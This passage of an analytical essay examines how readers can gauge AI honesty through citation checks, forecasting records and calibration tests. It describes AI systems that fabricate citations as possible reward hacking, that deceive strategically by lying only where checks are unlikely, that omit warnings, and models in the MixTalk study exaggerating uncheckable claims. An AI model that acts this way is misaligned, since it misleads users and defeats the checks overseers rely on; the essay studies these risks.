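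The department said that the corrections left the recommendations unchanged. If so, the recommendations never depended on the invented sources, which only made the report look better researched. Outsiders found the invented sources in both reports, which had many readers. An invented source in an internal memo is far less likely to be seen by a reader like Rudge.

### What a reference tells a reader now

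Long before language models, a reference was an unreliable sign that the author had read the source. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited. They also describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of those citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.

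Before language models, a lazy author still had to find a reference somewhere, usually in another paper's list, and inventing a convincing one took some effort and knowledge of the field. A plausible reference was therefore decent evidence that the work existed and that somebody had once thought it relevant. Now a language model can supply one in seconds to an author who has read nothing, so careful and careless authors can produce similar lists with similar effort, which is called pooling in Spence's signalling model.

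Readers can still usually assume that a reference exists. Even on SSRN, the worst of the four collections, only about 2% of references were invented. But the assumption that somebody read a source before choosing to cite it has probably weakened more than that figure suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit prominent researchers, as do the real references in the same papers. We would expect this if a model had suggested many of the real ones too.

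An invented reference shows that nobody read the source, while a real one is only weak evidence that the author did. That helps explain why courts give little weight to how many of the other citations are real. In a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the lawyer had learned of the problem. The lawyer said that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Although 90% accuracy might be tolerable in itself, a lawyer who cites 23 non-existent cases has not been opening the cases, and may not have opened the real ones either.

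An invented reference is weaker evidence of intent. Mata's lawyers seem to have believed at first that the cases they cited were real, and the judge based his finding of bad faith on what they did later. The reference is even weaker evidence that the model was dishonest, since models also invent references by mistake.

### Whether sanctions work

Penalties for authors have become much harsher. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for anyone who submits a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds such papers through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the suspension, it may require an author's next papers, typically three, to pass peer review elsewhere first.

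Suppose that looking up every reference in a paper takes two hours and that a suspension would be as bad for the author as losing 200 hours of work. By the threshold V/(V + L), skipping the check is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 2/202, or about 1%. If one in five unchecked lists contains an invented reference, arXiv needs to catch only about 5% of those lists to make checking worthwhile, so even weak enforcement should persuade an author who thinks it through.

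Some authors may not know that models invent references, and some may not know about arXiv's ban, which a senior arXiv volunteer announced in a thread on X rather than on a formal policy page, according to the librarian Aaron Tay. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports a worry that papers arXiv rejects may go to other sites.

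Both large audits end before the ban began, so they can't show whether it has worked. The moderators' workload has not fallen. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. In October arXiv limited each author to two papers a month, but submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

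Courts punish invented citations unevenly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations, while the majority only told the lawyer to take more care. Some courts have also tightened their rules, and one US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, but they can lose a case or have to pay costs over a fake citation.

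The number of court cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent cases. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in the following six weeks. If only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of those added must be from earlier quarters.

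Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That seems plausible, because courts had been imposing fines for three years while the number of cases grew. Fear of sanctions may still have helped by making lawyers check more or choose better tools. The quarterly counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

Lawyers may also correct only the errors that somebody has caught. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in a brief did not exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the real cases had decided. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

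### How a penalty reaches the model

In all these cases, the people or firms who put their names to the text bore the penalty. Such penalties can affect later models only through training or through what customers buy.

Training could encourage models to invent citations if the graders don't look sources up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The models answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation to give. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the further-trained ones.

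Naboulsi also varied whether the prompt asked for citations. Across twelve versions, asking for them raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Naboulsi also built a simple automatic grader that scored answers on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

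A developer who used such a grader would reward invention. But the study doesn't show that real developers did this, or that rewards caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also produce more citations, good and bad, when asked for them. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most where inventing a source was most tempting, but it did not. The study also used fairly small models with public weights, and the leading systems may behave differently.

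Customers can press developers to improve by switching to tools that invent less, if they can tell which tools those are. Charlotin has compared legal-software vendors' past and current claims about hallucinations. Most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools with access to case databases still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. A law firm that believed the marketing could have paid for a specialist tool to avoid fines and still cited an invented case in a filing.

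## Predictions and track records

If an AI system says in March that the opposition will win an election in June, anyone who kept the forecast can compare it with the result without opening a source. The system also can't pick the result to suit its answer, as it could pick a study. A dated prediction therefore seems a stronger test than a citation that hardly any reader will open. For an unhedged yes-or-no prediction about a public event, the detection probability p could be close to 1, and then even a small loss L would deter a sender from making one up.

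Most predictions give a reader little evidence that an AI system is honest, partly because they can't be checked until much later. A model that forecasts the results of the 2030 census will probably be out of service before anyone can check its forecast, so whatever readers conclude will apply at best to its successors.

Few claims can be stated as checkable predictions. The warning that regular ibuprofen can strain the kidneys is not a definite prediction about one patient, whose kidneys may get worse without the drug or stay healthy with it. The patient wants to compare two futures, but only one of them will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same difficulty with policy questions, such as whether a party's victory would harm the economy. If the economy does badly after the party wins, it may have been doing badly already, and that may be why the party won.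 Alexander reports that forecasting researchers are trying to get round this with the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens instead.

A system that chooses its own questions can be right nearly every time by forecasting only near-certainties. A system that talks to many people separately can also produce impressive records by luck. Suppose an assistant gives 1,024 users ten yes-or-no predictions each and decides each one by coin flip. On average, one user will see all ten come true and may conclude that the assistant forecasts well. A track record is much stronger evidence if somebody else picks the questions and counts every prediction.

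### Calibration and the Brier score

Most useful forecasts are probabilities. An event with a 70% chance of happening has a 30% chance of not happening, so testers judge a forecaster on many forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes a lot of data. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, there is still a 30% chance that fewer than six or more than eight of them happen. With a hundred such forecasts, the chance that the share of events that happen differs from 70% by more than ten percentage points falls to about 2%.

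The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts are from outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and scores 0.5² = 0.25. Another forecaster correctly sorts the days into those with a 90% chance of rain and those with a 10% chance. This forecaster is also calibrated, but is off by 0.1 on nine days in ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, for a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Both pass a calibration test, but only the second forecaster helps people decide which days to take an umbrella.

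The Brier score also depends on the climate. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who says 1% every day scores 0.0099, which is far better than 0.09 and takes no skill. Comparing forecasters' scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions.

### Why it pays to state one's true probability

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but says f. The forecaster then expects a Brier score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to

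p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecast does not affect the first term. The second is zero if f equals p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If we averaged the absolute differences without squaring them, the same forecaster would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best by exaggerating.

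A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives the example of a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy a certain asset. Suppose the analyst pays a penalty of 100 times the Brier score and earns a commission of 20 times the forecast, because a higher forecast sells more. If the analyst believes the probability is p, the best forecast is p + 20/(2 × 100), or ten percentage points higher. An analyst who believes 50% should therefore say 60%, which adds 1 to the expected penalty and 2 to the commission. Making the penalty ten times heavier shrinks the exaggeration to one point but doesn't remove it, because the Brier score squares the error and so barely penalises a small lie. Senders in Kartik's model of lying costs also exaggerate.

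A forecasting contest can itself give people a reason to misreport their beliefs. If only the winner gets a prize, a middling forecaster may be more likely to win with extreme forecasts than with the probabilities they actually believe.

An analyst who adds ten percentage points to every probability estimate will eventually fail a calibration test, because events forecast at 60% will happen only half the time. Calibration tests are much worse at detecting forecasters who know nothing about their subject.

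### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can also be calibrated, even if an opponent picks each outcome after studying all the earlier forecasts.

The ignorant forecaster, called Bob in this literature, has to randomise his forecasts. If he followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make it rain whenever Bob put the chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. When Bob draws his forecast at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without seeing the forecast.

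In a simple scheme of this kind, Bob uses only round figures (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and tallies how many more or fewer rainy days each has had than he predicted. If any tally is at zero, he uses that figure. Otherwise, since there can't be too few rainy days at 0% or too many at 100%, two neighbouring figures must have errors in opposite directions, and he chooses randomly between them. If there have been three rainy days too many on his 40% days and one too few on his 50% days, he says 50% with probability 3/4 and 40% with probability 1/4. Rain would reduce the error at 50% or increase the one at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the good and bad effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains. His errors therefore stay small compared with the number of forecasts, and a finer scale makes them smaller still.

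Bob ends up calibrated without having learned anything about the weather. A stricter test might be expected to expose him, but Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that none will under certain conditions, which Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, examine one by one. In this setting:

- The tester, Alice, knows nothing about the process behind the weather, so her test has to be likely to pass an informed forecaster whatever that process is.
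- The test uses only the forecasts Bob actually makes and the outcomes that follow.
- Alice has a finite amount of data.
- Bob knows the test and can randomise.

If an informed forecaster passes such a test with a probability of at least 95%, then Bob has a strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the weather does. The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew nature's strategy, he could pass by stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single random strategy does about as well against every strategy nature could use. The proof shows that this strategy exists but not how to find it, which may be hard. In 2007, Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate.

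Eran Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to tests that run forever. Sandroni and Shmaya then considered the case where Alice knows that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. With finite data, Bob can still manipulate any test she could use. Alice has a test that Bob can't be confident of passing only if she has both this knowledge and infinite data.

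The most demanding condition is that the test must pass an informed forecaster whatever the process is. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still scores 0.25 when predicting its tosses, so Alice can't insist on a better score without failing some real experts. But if she knows that the chance of rain is always either 90% or 10%, she can insist on a score below 0.15 over a long period, because a real expert will score about 0.09. If the two kinds of day are equally common and Bob can't tell them apart, he will score at least 0.25 on average. Real testers usually know something about how predictable their subject is, so they are rarely as limited as Alice is in the theorem.

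### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

Alice can also drop the condition that the test uses only forecasts Bob actually makes. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) have Bob hand over a complete theory in advance, including what he would forecast after runs of weather that never occur. They construct a test that an informed forecaster is certain to pass. Whatever random strategy Bob uses, he is certain to fail on some sequences of weather. They prove that the set of these sequences is topologically large, but do not claim that Bob is likely to meet one, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth.

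Tests of this sort may suit AI systems better than people, because a tester can run copies of an AI model on as many invented histories as the budget allows, while no human expert could write out a forecast for every possible history.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, while another gives either 90% or 10% and leans the right way on nine days out of ten. Each success is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under the bolder forecasts as under the 50% forecasts, and the one failure is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. The whole record is 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40, times as likely under the bolder forecasts. Ten days are therefore enough to strongly favour the bolder forecaster, even though both may be calibrated.

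Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, review a 2008 result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, which shows that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, either a test comparing them identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were nearly as good. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test may also return no verdict, but it never ranks a rival above a forecaster who has the correct model. They show that it is essentially the only test with this property that treats both forecasters alike and satisfies one further mild condition. However, the test needs an infinite sequence of data.

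If both forecasters are ignorant, a comparison may show only which of them guessed better. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, therefore try to keep ignorant forecasters from taking part. Their contract pays Bob the amount by which his Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed Bob can't expect to do worse than his rival, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob would expect to lose money if his rival were informed. The contract works even with a single forecast, but it assumes that an ignorant Bob judges every offer by its worst case, and a more optimistic one might accept.

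*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) describes a contract that doesn't need that assumption. An expert here is someone who can find things out, and a charlatan is someone who can't. The person being tested receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. In one example, there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. If he thinks the theories are equally likely beforehand, the study cuts his risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%.

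Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty 100 and the cost of the study 5. An undecided expert who runs the study expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5. An undecided charlatan expects 45 − 50 = −5, and refuses. But a charlatan who is more than 60% confident in either theory expects to gain and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter a charlatan whatever the charlatan believes. Their contract does deter people who know they can't tell which theory is right. A developer could try something similar in training, by scoring "I don't know" at zero and bad forecasts below zero, but it would probably fail in the same way with models that are confidently wrong.

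### Staying calibrated while hiding information

A dishonest forecaster may know the probabilities perfectly well and prefer that others don't. Calibration leaves plenty of room for this.

Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 50% on the other half, and a forecaster knows which days are which. It rains on 70% of days overall, so the forecaster would be calibrated even if they said 70% every day. Now suppose the forecaster owns an indoor hall that people rent for parties whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 60%. If the forecasts are truthful, people rent the hall on half of all days. If the forecast is always 70%, they rent it every day, and no calibration test will show that the forecasts are untruthful.

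Jain and Perchet work out how far a forecaster can take this. In their model, a receiver keeps a record of past forecasts and outcomes. As long as the record is calibrated, within a margin that narrows over time, the receiver believes each new forecast. If it isn't, the forecaster incurs a penalty. The paper illustrates the test with ten days of weather, on which one forecaster tells the truth, another blurs it and a third exaggerates it.

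| Forecasts | Rain on days with the higher forecast | Rain on days with the lower forecast | Passes the calibration test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (truthful) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 60% or 40% (blurred) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes | 0.24 |
| 100% or 0% (exaggerated) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | No | 0.20 |

The original example does not include the Brier scores, which are added here. The exaggerated forecasts fail the calibration test and the blurred ones pass, even though the exaggerated ones have the better Brier score and are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

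Jain and Perchet prove that this is the general pattern for a wide class of processes. In the long run, a calibrated forecaster can group days with different probabilities, in any proportions, and forecast the group's average for all of them, but cannot make forecasts more extreme than the true probabilities. If the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, the most an informed forecaster can gain equals the value of a *Bayesian persuasion* problem, in which the sender publicly commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Such a commitment is usually hard to make credible, but here the test makes it credible because the receiver believes anyone who passes.

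Another example is an imaginary financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. Each day, the platform knows whether the chance is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site looking for more information. For some weightings of these two aims, its best policy is to say either 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, it says 15% on eight ninths of the 5% days and one ninth of the 95% days, and 85% on the rest. So on one day in nine, the platform tells users that the market will probably do the opposite of what it expects, yet its forecasts remain perfectly calibrated.

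Jain and Perchet show that a user who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well, in the long run, as with any single fixed action. The party planners, who rent the hall every day, do no worse than if they had ignored the forecasts and always or never rented it. But they lose the benefit of knowing on which days to rent it.

A proper scoring rule penalises blurring. In the hall example, truthful forecasts would score 0.17 on average, while saying 70% every day scores 0.21. But the hall's owner may accept a slightly worse score for twice the rent. The planners also can't tell that information is missing. An honest forecaster who knew only that it rains on 70% of days would say the same thing and score the same, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 between honest ignorance and deliberate vagueness.

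The planners would notice the difference only if they knew that a score of 0.17 was possible. A rival who correctly said 90% and 50% would show them that it was, so comparing forecasters can help reveal concealment as well as ignorance. It helps less if the rivals also own halls, or if they are all copies of the same model.

### What AI forecasting contests measure

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the usual kinds of question. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Its score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. This scoring rule is also proper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25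 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. A 20-point gap means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3% less. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

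Other contests show similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems had probably caught up by July.

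Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but one of its objections matters here. It argues that the AI systems rely on market prices, so their forecasts will change whenever the market moves. A system that copied a good market price would score well without working anything out itself. Good Judgment also says Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what they can show about longer-term forecasts.

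A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. Earlier in the summer, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, and AI then solved one. One miss proves little, because about one in twenty events that calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance will happen. Underestimating progress every year looks more like poor calibration on that subject.

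These contests measure skill well because they give forecasters little reason to be dishonest. The organisers choose the questions, and the bots' makers have nothing to gain from what readers do with the answers. Under a proper scoring rule, a dishonest system does best by stating its true probabilities, just as an honest one does. It might also benefit from a good record, which could make people trust it later. Honest and dishonest systems with the same knowledge should therefore score equally well, which is another case of pooling. A high score shows that a system can work out the right probability, but not that it will report that probability to a customer.

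The scores could still help expose concealment, because they show what a system can know. Suppose a model scores 0.12 on contest questions and a worse 0.20 on equally hard questions from clients of a company that profits from the clients' decisions. Clients who saw only the 0.20 would have no reason to think it was poor. Someone with both scores could ask the model the clients' questions again, without mentioning the company, and see whether its forecasts improved.

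## Being accurate only where checks are expected

Forecasting contests, news audits and citation checks all grade a system on claims that somebody was going to check. A dishonest system that could recognize these claims would get them right and mislead people elsewhere. Such a system is a *strategic deceiver*, and its record on checked claims may look almost the same as an honest system's.

### How a strategic deceiver sorts its claims

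Suppose an online pharmacy runs the assistant that answers the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and the assistant is trying to sell ibuprofen. Its answer makes ten claims, three of which have links. The assistant thinks a lie has a 50% chance of being detected in a linked claim and a 1% chance in an unlinked one. If each undetected lie gains V = 1 and each detected lie loses L = 2, a lie is worth −0.5 on average in a linked claim and 0.97 in an unlinked one. Lying in all ten claims is therefore worth 5.29 on average, while lying only in the seven unlinked claims is worth 6.79.

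The accurate claims also make the false ones more believable. People trust an answer more when it has links, even if they don't open them, and those who do open one find that it supports the text.

The assistant can mislead in several ways where it expects no check. It could say that it searched for reports of kidney damage and found none, which only someone with the pharmacy's logs could refute. It could leave out the regulator's warning about regular use. Or it could say, truthfully, that most people who take a single tablet have no trouble, while knowing that the reader plans to take ibuprofen every day. Omissions and misleading truths are safest for the assistant because they give a fact-checker no false sentence to find. A reader who later learns of the warning still can't easily show that the assistant left it out on purpose.

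### What ten passed checks are worth now

Ten passed checks multiplied the odds of honesty by about 101,000 when the alternative was a careless fabricator whose citations hold up 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the dishonest system is right on 90% of the claims a reader checks, and the honest one on 95%. Each passed check then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and ten of them multiply the odds by only about 1.7. A reader who started at even odds would be 63% sure that the system is honest.

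More checks only slowly help a reader tell an honest system from one that is accurate only where checks are expected. An honest system fails one check in twenty, and each failure halves the odds that it is honest. Allowing for those failures, a reader would typically need about 140 checks of an honest system to multiply those odds by ten. Two or three checks would be enough to do the same when the alternative is the careless fabricator.

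Passed checks are therefore weak evidence about the claims that nobody checks. Suppose those claims are true 95% of the time if the system is honest and 30% of the time if it is a strategic deceiver. If the two are equally likely, the reader should give an unchecked claim a 62.5% chance of being true. Ten passed checks raise that to 71%, whereas they would raise it to almost 95% if the only alternative to honesty were careless fabrication. To learn more from each check, the reader has to check claims that a deceiver would have expected to go unchecked, which is the main argument for choosing them at random.

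### An adviser with a reputation to spend

A deceiver can also choose when to be accurate. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, and who can tell which only from the adviser's behaviour. If an enemy lies immediately, it gains once and then loses the client's trust. It may do better to build trust with accurate and valuable advice, then lie when a lie is worth more than continued trust.

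For example, suppose a client consults a hostile adviser every week. A successful lie would usually gain the adviser 1, but each week there is a one-in-fifty chance that it would gain 100. The client discovers any lie afterwards and never listens again. If the adviser values a gain 1% less for each week it has to wait, and plans to hold out for a big opportunity, its reputation is worth about 66. It will therefore tell the truth until a lie is worth 100.

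A client learns nothing about this adviser from a year of good advice about small matters, because an enemy would have given the same advice. Good advice in a week when a lie was worth 100 would be much stronger evidence of honesty. A client who understood this would be more suspicious in such weeks, so the enemy would gain less than in the example.

Most questions people ask AI assistants are probably like the small weeks. A long record of sound answers about recipes and spreadsheets is weak evidence that a system would be honest about which company's software a government should buy. Sobel's adviser has to bear the consequences of its reputation, but a model may have no stake in what happens to its reputation after its developer replaces it. A model whose copies answer everyone's questions can also build that reputation much faster than a human adviser could.

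### Answers that a human checker would accept

Sobel's enemy plans ahead, but training could produce similar behaviour in a system that doesn't plan. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described how in its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond appears safe. But a plan might end with a thief taking the diamond and tampering with the cameras so that the video still looks good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

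They train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would get every one of those cases right:

- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond as being and puts that into human terms. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, for instance, while the question is simply whether the diamond is in the vault.
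- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a person watching the video would be wrong. If the thief has tampered with the camera too subtly for anyone to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training uses only questions that people can answer, so it can't distinguish between the two. If people mislabel some training cases, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

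With better cameras and more careful people, the two would differ in fewer cases. But a human simulator would then learn to predict what better-equipped people would conclude. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor.

A reader who can check only what the trainers could check can't use a passed check to tell these reporters apart, because both are equally likely to pass. The human simulator need not intend to deceive anyone, and whether its answers count as lies depends on whether the predictor's calculations count as its beliefs. Even if they aren't lies, its answers would be wrong in exactly the cases where people most need to ask.

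Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized this worry as a theorem. In one of their examples, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward an answer about sunshine only for fitting what they can observe, not for being true. An honest agent would give its own best estimate, while another might give the answer that the evaluation would accept. If the evaluation is always right during training, both earn the same reward.

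Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. This doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, because training might still usually produce an honest agent if honesty is easier to learn. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine the system's internals and not only its answers.

### How models behave when half the facts are checkable

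*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, February 2026) tested language models in a game called MixTalk, in which a sender knows the true values of several attributes and a receiver has to estimate them. The game had three scenarios, which were a job application, a medical insurance claim and a used-car listing. The receiver could use a tool to check six of the 12 attributes in the small version and 12 of the 24 in the large one. In the used-car listing, for example, the receiver could check the car's service records but not how gently its owner had driven it.

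The sender chose which attributes to mention and what values to claim, and added a short persuasive statement. Its goal was for the receiver to be right about some attributes and overestimate others. The sender paid for each claim. The receiver could make only two to eight checks, depending on the version, and paid for each one. Some of the checking tools gave unreliable results. If a fully reliable tool contradicted any claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion in that episode but still paid for its claims.

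Five models each played both sender and receiver, and each pairing played 90 episodes. Mahmud and colleagues call a misstatement about a checkable attribute *fabrication* and one about an uncheckable attribute *exaggeration*. They measured how far each claim was from the truth and weighted that distance by the attribute's importance to the sender. The table shows the results for the small version, where 0 means no misstatement.

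| Sender | Fabrication (checkable) | Exaggeration (uncheckable) | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Three of the five models distorted the uncheckable attributes more than the checkable ones, as a strategic deceiver would. GPT-5-mini showed the clearest difference. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite and fabricated slightly more than it exaggerated. GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing but left out about half of the attributes, weighted by importance.

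In the large version, Gemini 3 Flash also exaggerated more than it fabricated (0.21 compared with 0.07), and it left out 77% of the attributes by weight. Kimi K2's exaggeration rose to 0.40 while its fabrication stayed at 0.20. GPT-4.1-mini again misstated nothing.

These scores are only rough evidence that the models responded to the checks. A sender that mentions fewer attributes has fewer chances to misstate them, so omitting many of them lowers both scores. The weights also depend on the sender's rewards. If the attributes most worth inflating were mostly uncheckable, exaggeration would exceed fabrication even in a game with no checks.

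Some models did well by fabricating. Kimi K2 had the highest average payoff of any sender in the small version, 0.53, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini. In the large version, receivers caught Kimi K2's fabrications more often, and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it. Mahmud and colleagues report that Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi K2 but was caught far less often, which suggests that it chose more carefully what to misstate and what to leave out. Gemini 3 Flash also fabricated, but it had the lowest payoff in the small version.

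To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed the tools and made claims free, Grok's fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When they showed the receiver the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared, but Grok left out more and mainly revealed favourable information.

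The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under full checking and least accurate with no checking. Greater omission therefore offset only part of the benefit of checking, at least for this pair of models. The version without tools also changed the cost of making claims, which may explain some of the increase in lying.

The models' incentives came from the prompts, which told the sender that it must communicate persuasively to maximise its payoff and explained when a check would make it lose its reward. The prompts even suggested plausible excuses for omissions, such as privacy. The experiment therefore shows what these models can do when given such instructions, but it is little evidence of what they would do without them.

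### Leaving things out

A receiver can defend against omission by assuming the worst about whatever is missing, but the receivers in MixTalk hardly did this. In the large version, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini gave missing attributes, on average, about the same values they would have expected before reading the message. A sender could therefore hide a bad value and have the receiver treat it as an ordinary one.

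People make a similar mistake when others withhold information. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, a sender could either reveal a true number or stay silent, and earned more if the receiver guessed high. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted this accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers. Readers of AI answers rarely learn what an assistant left out, so they get little of the feedback that might teach them to be suspicious.

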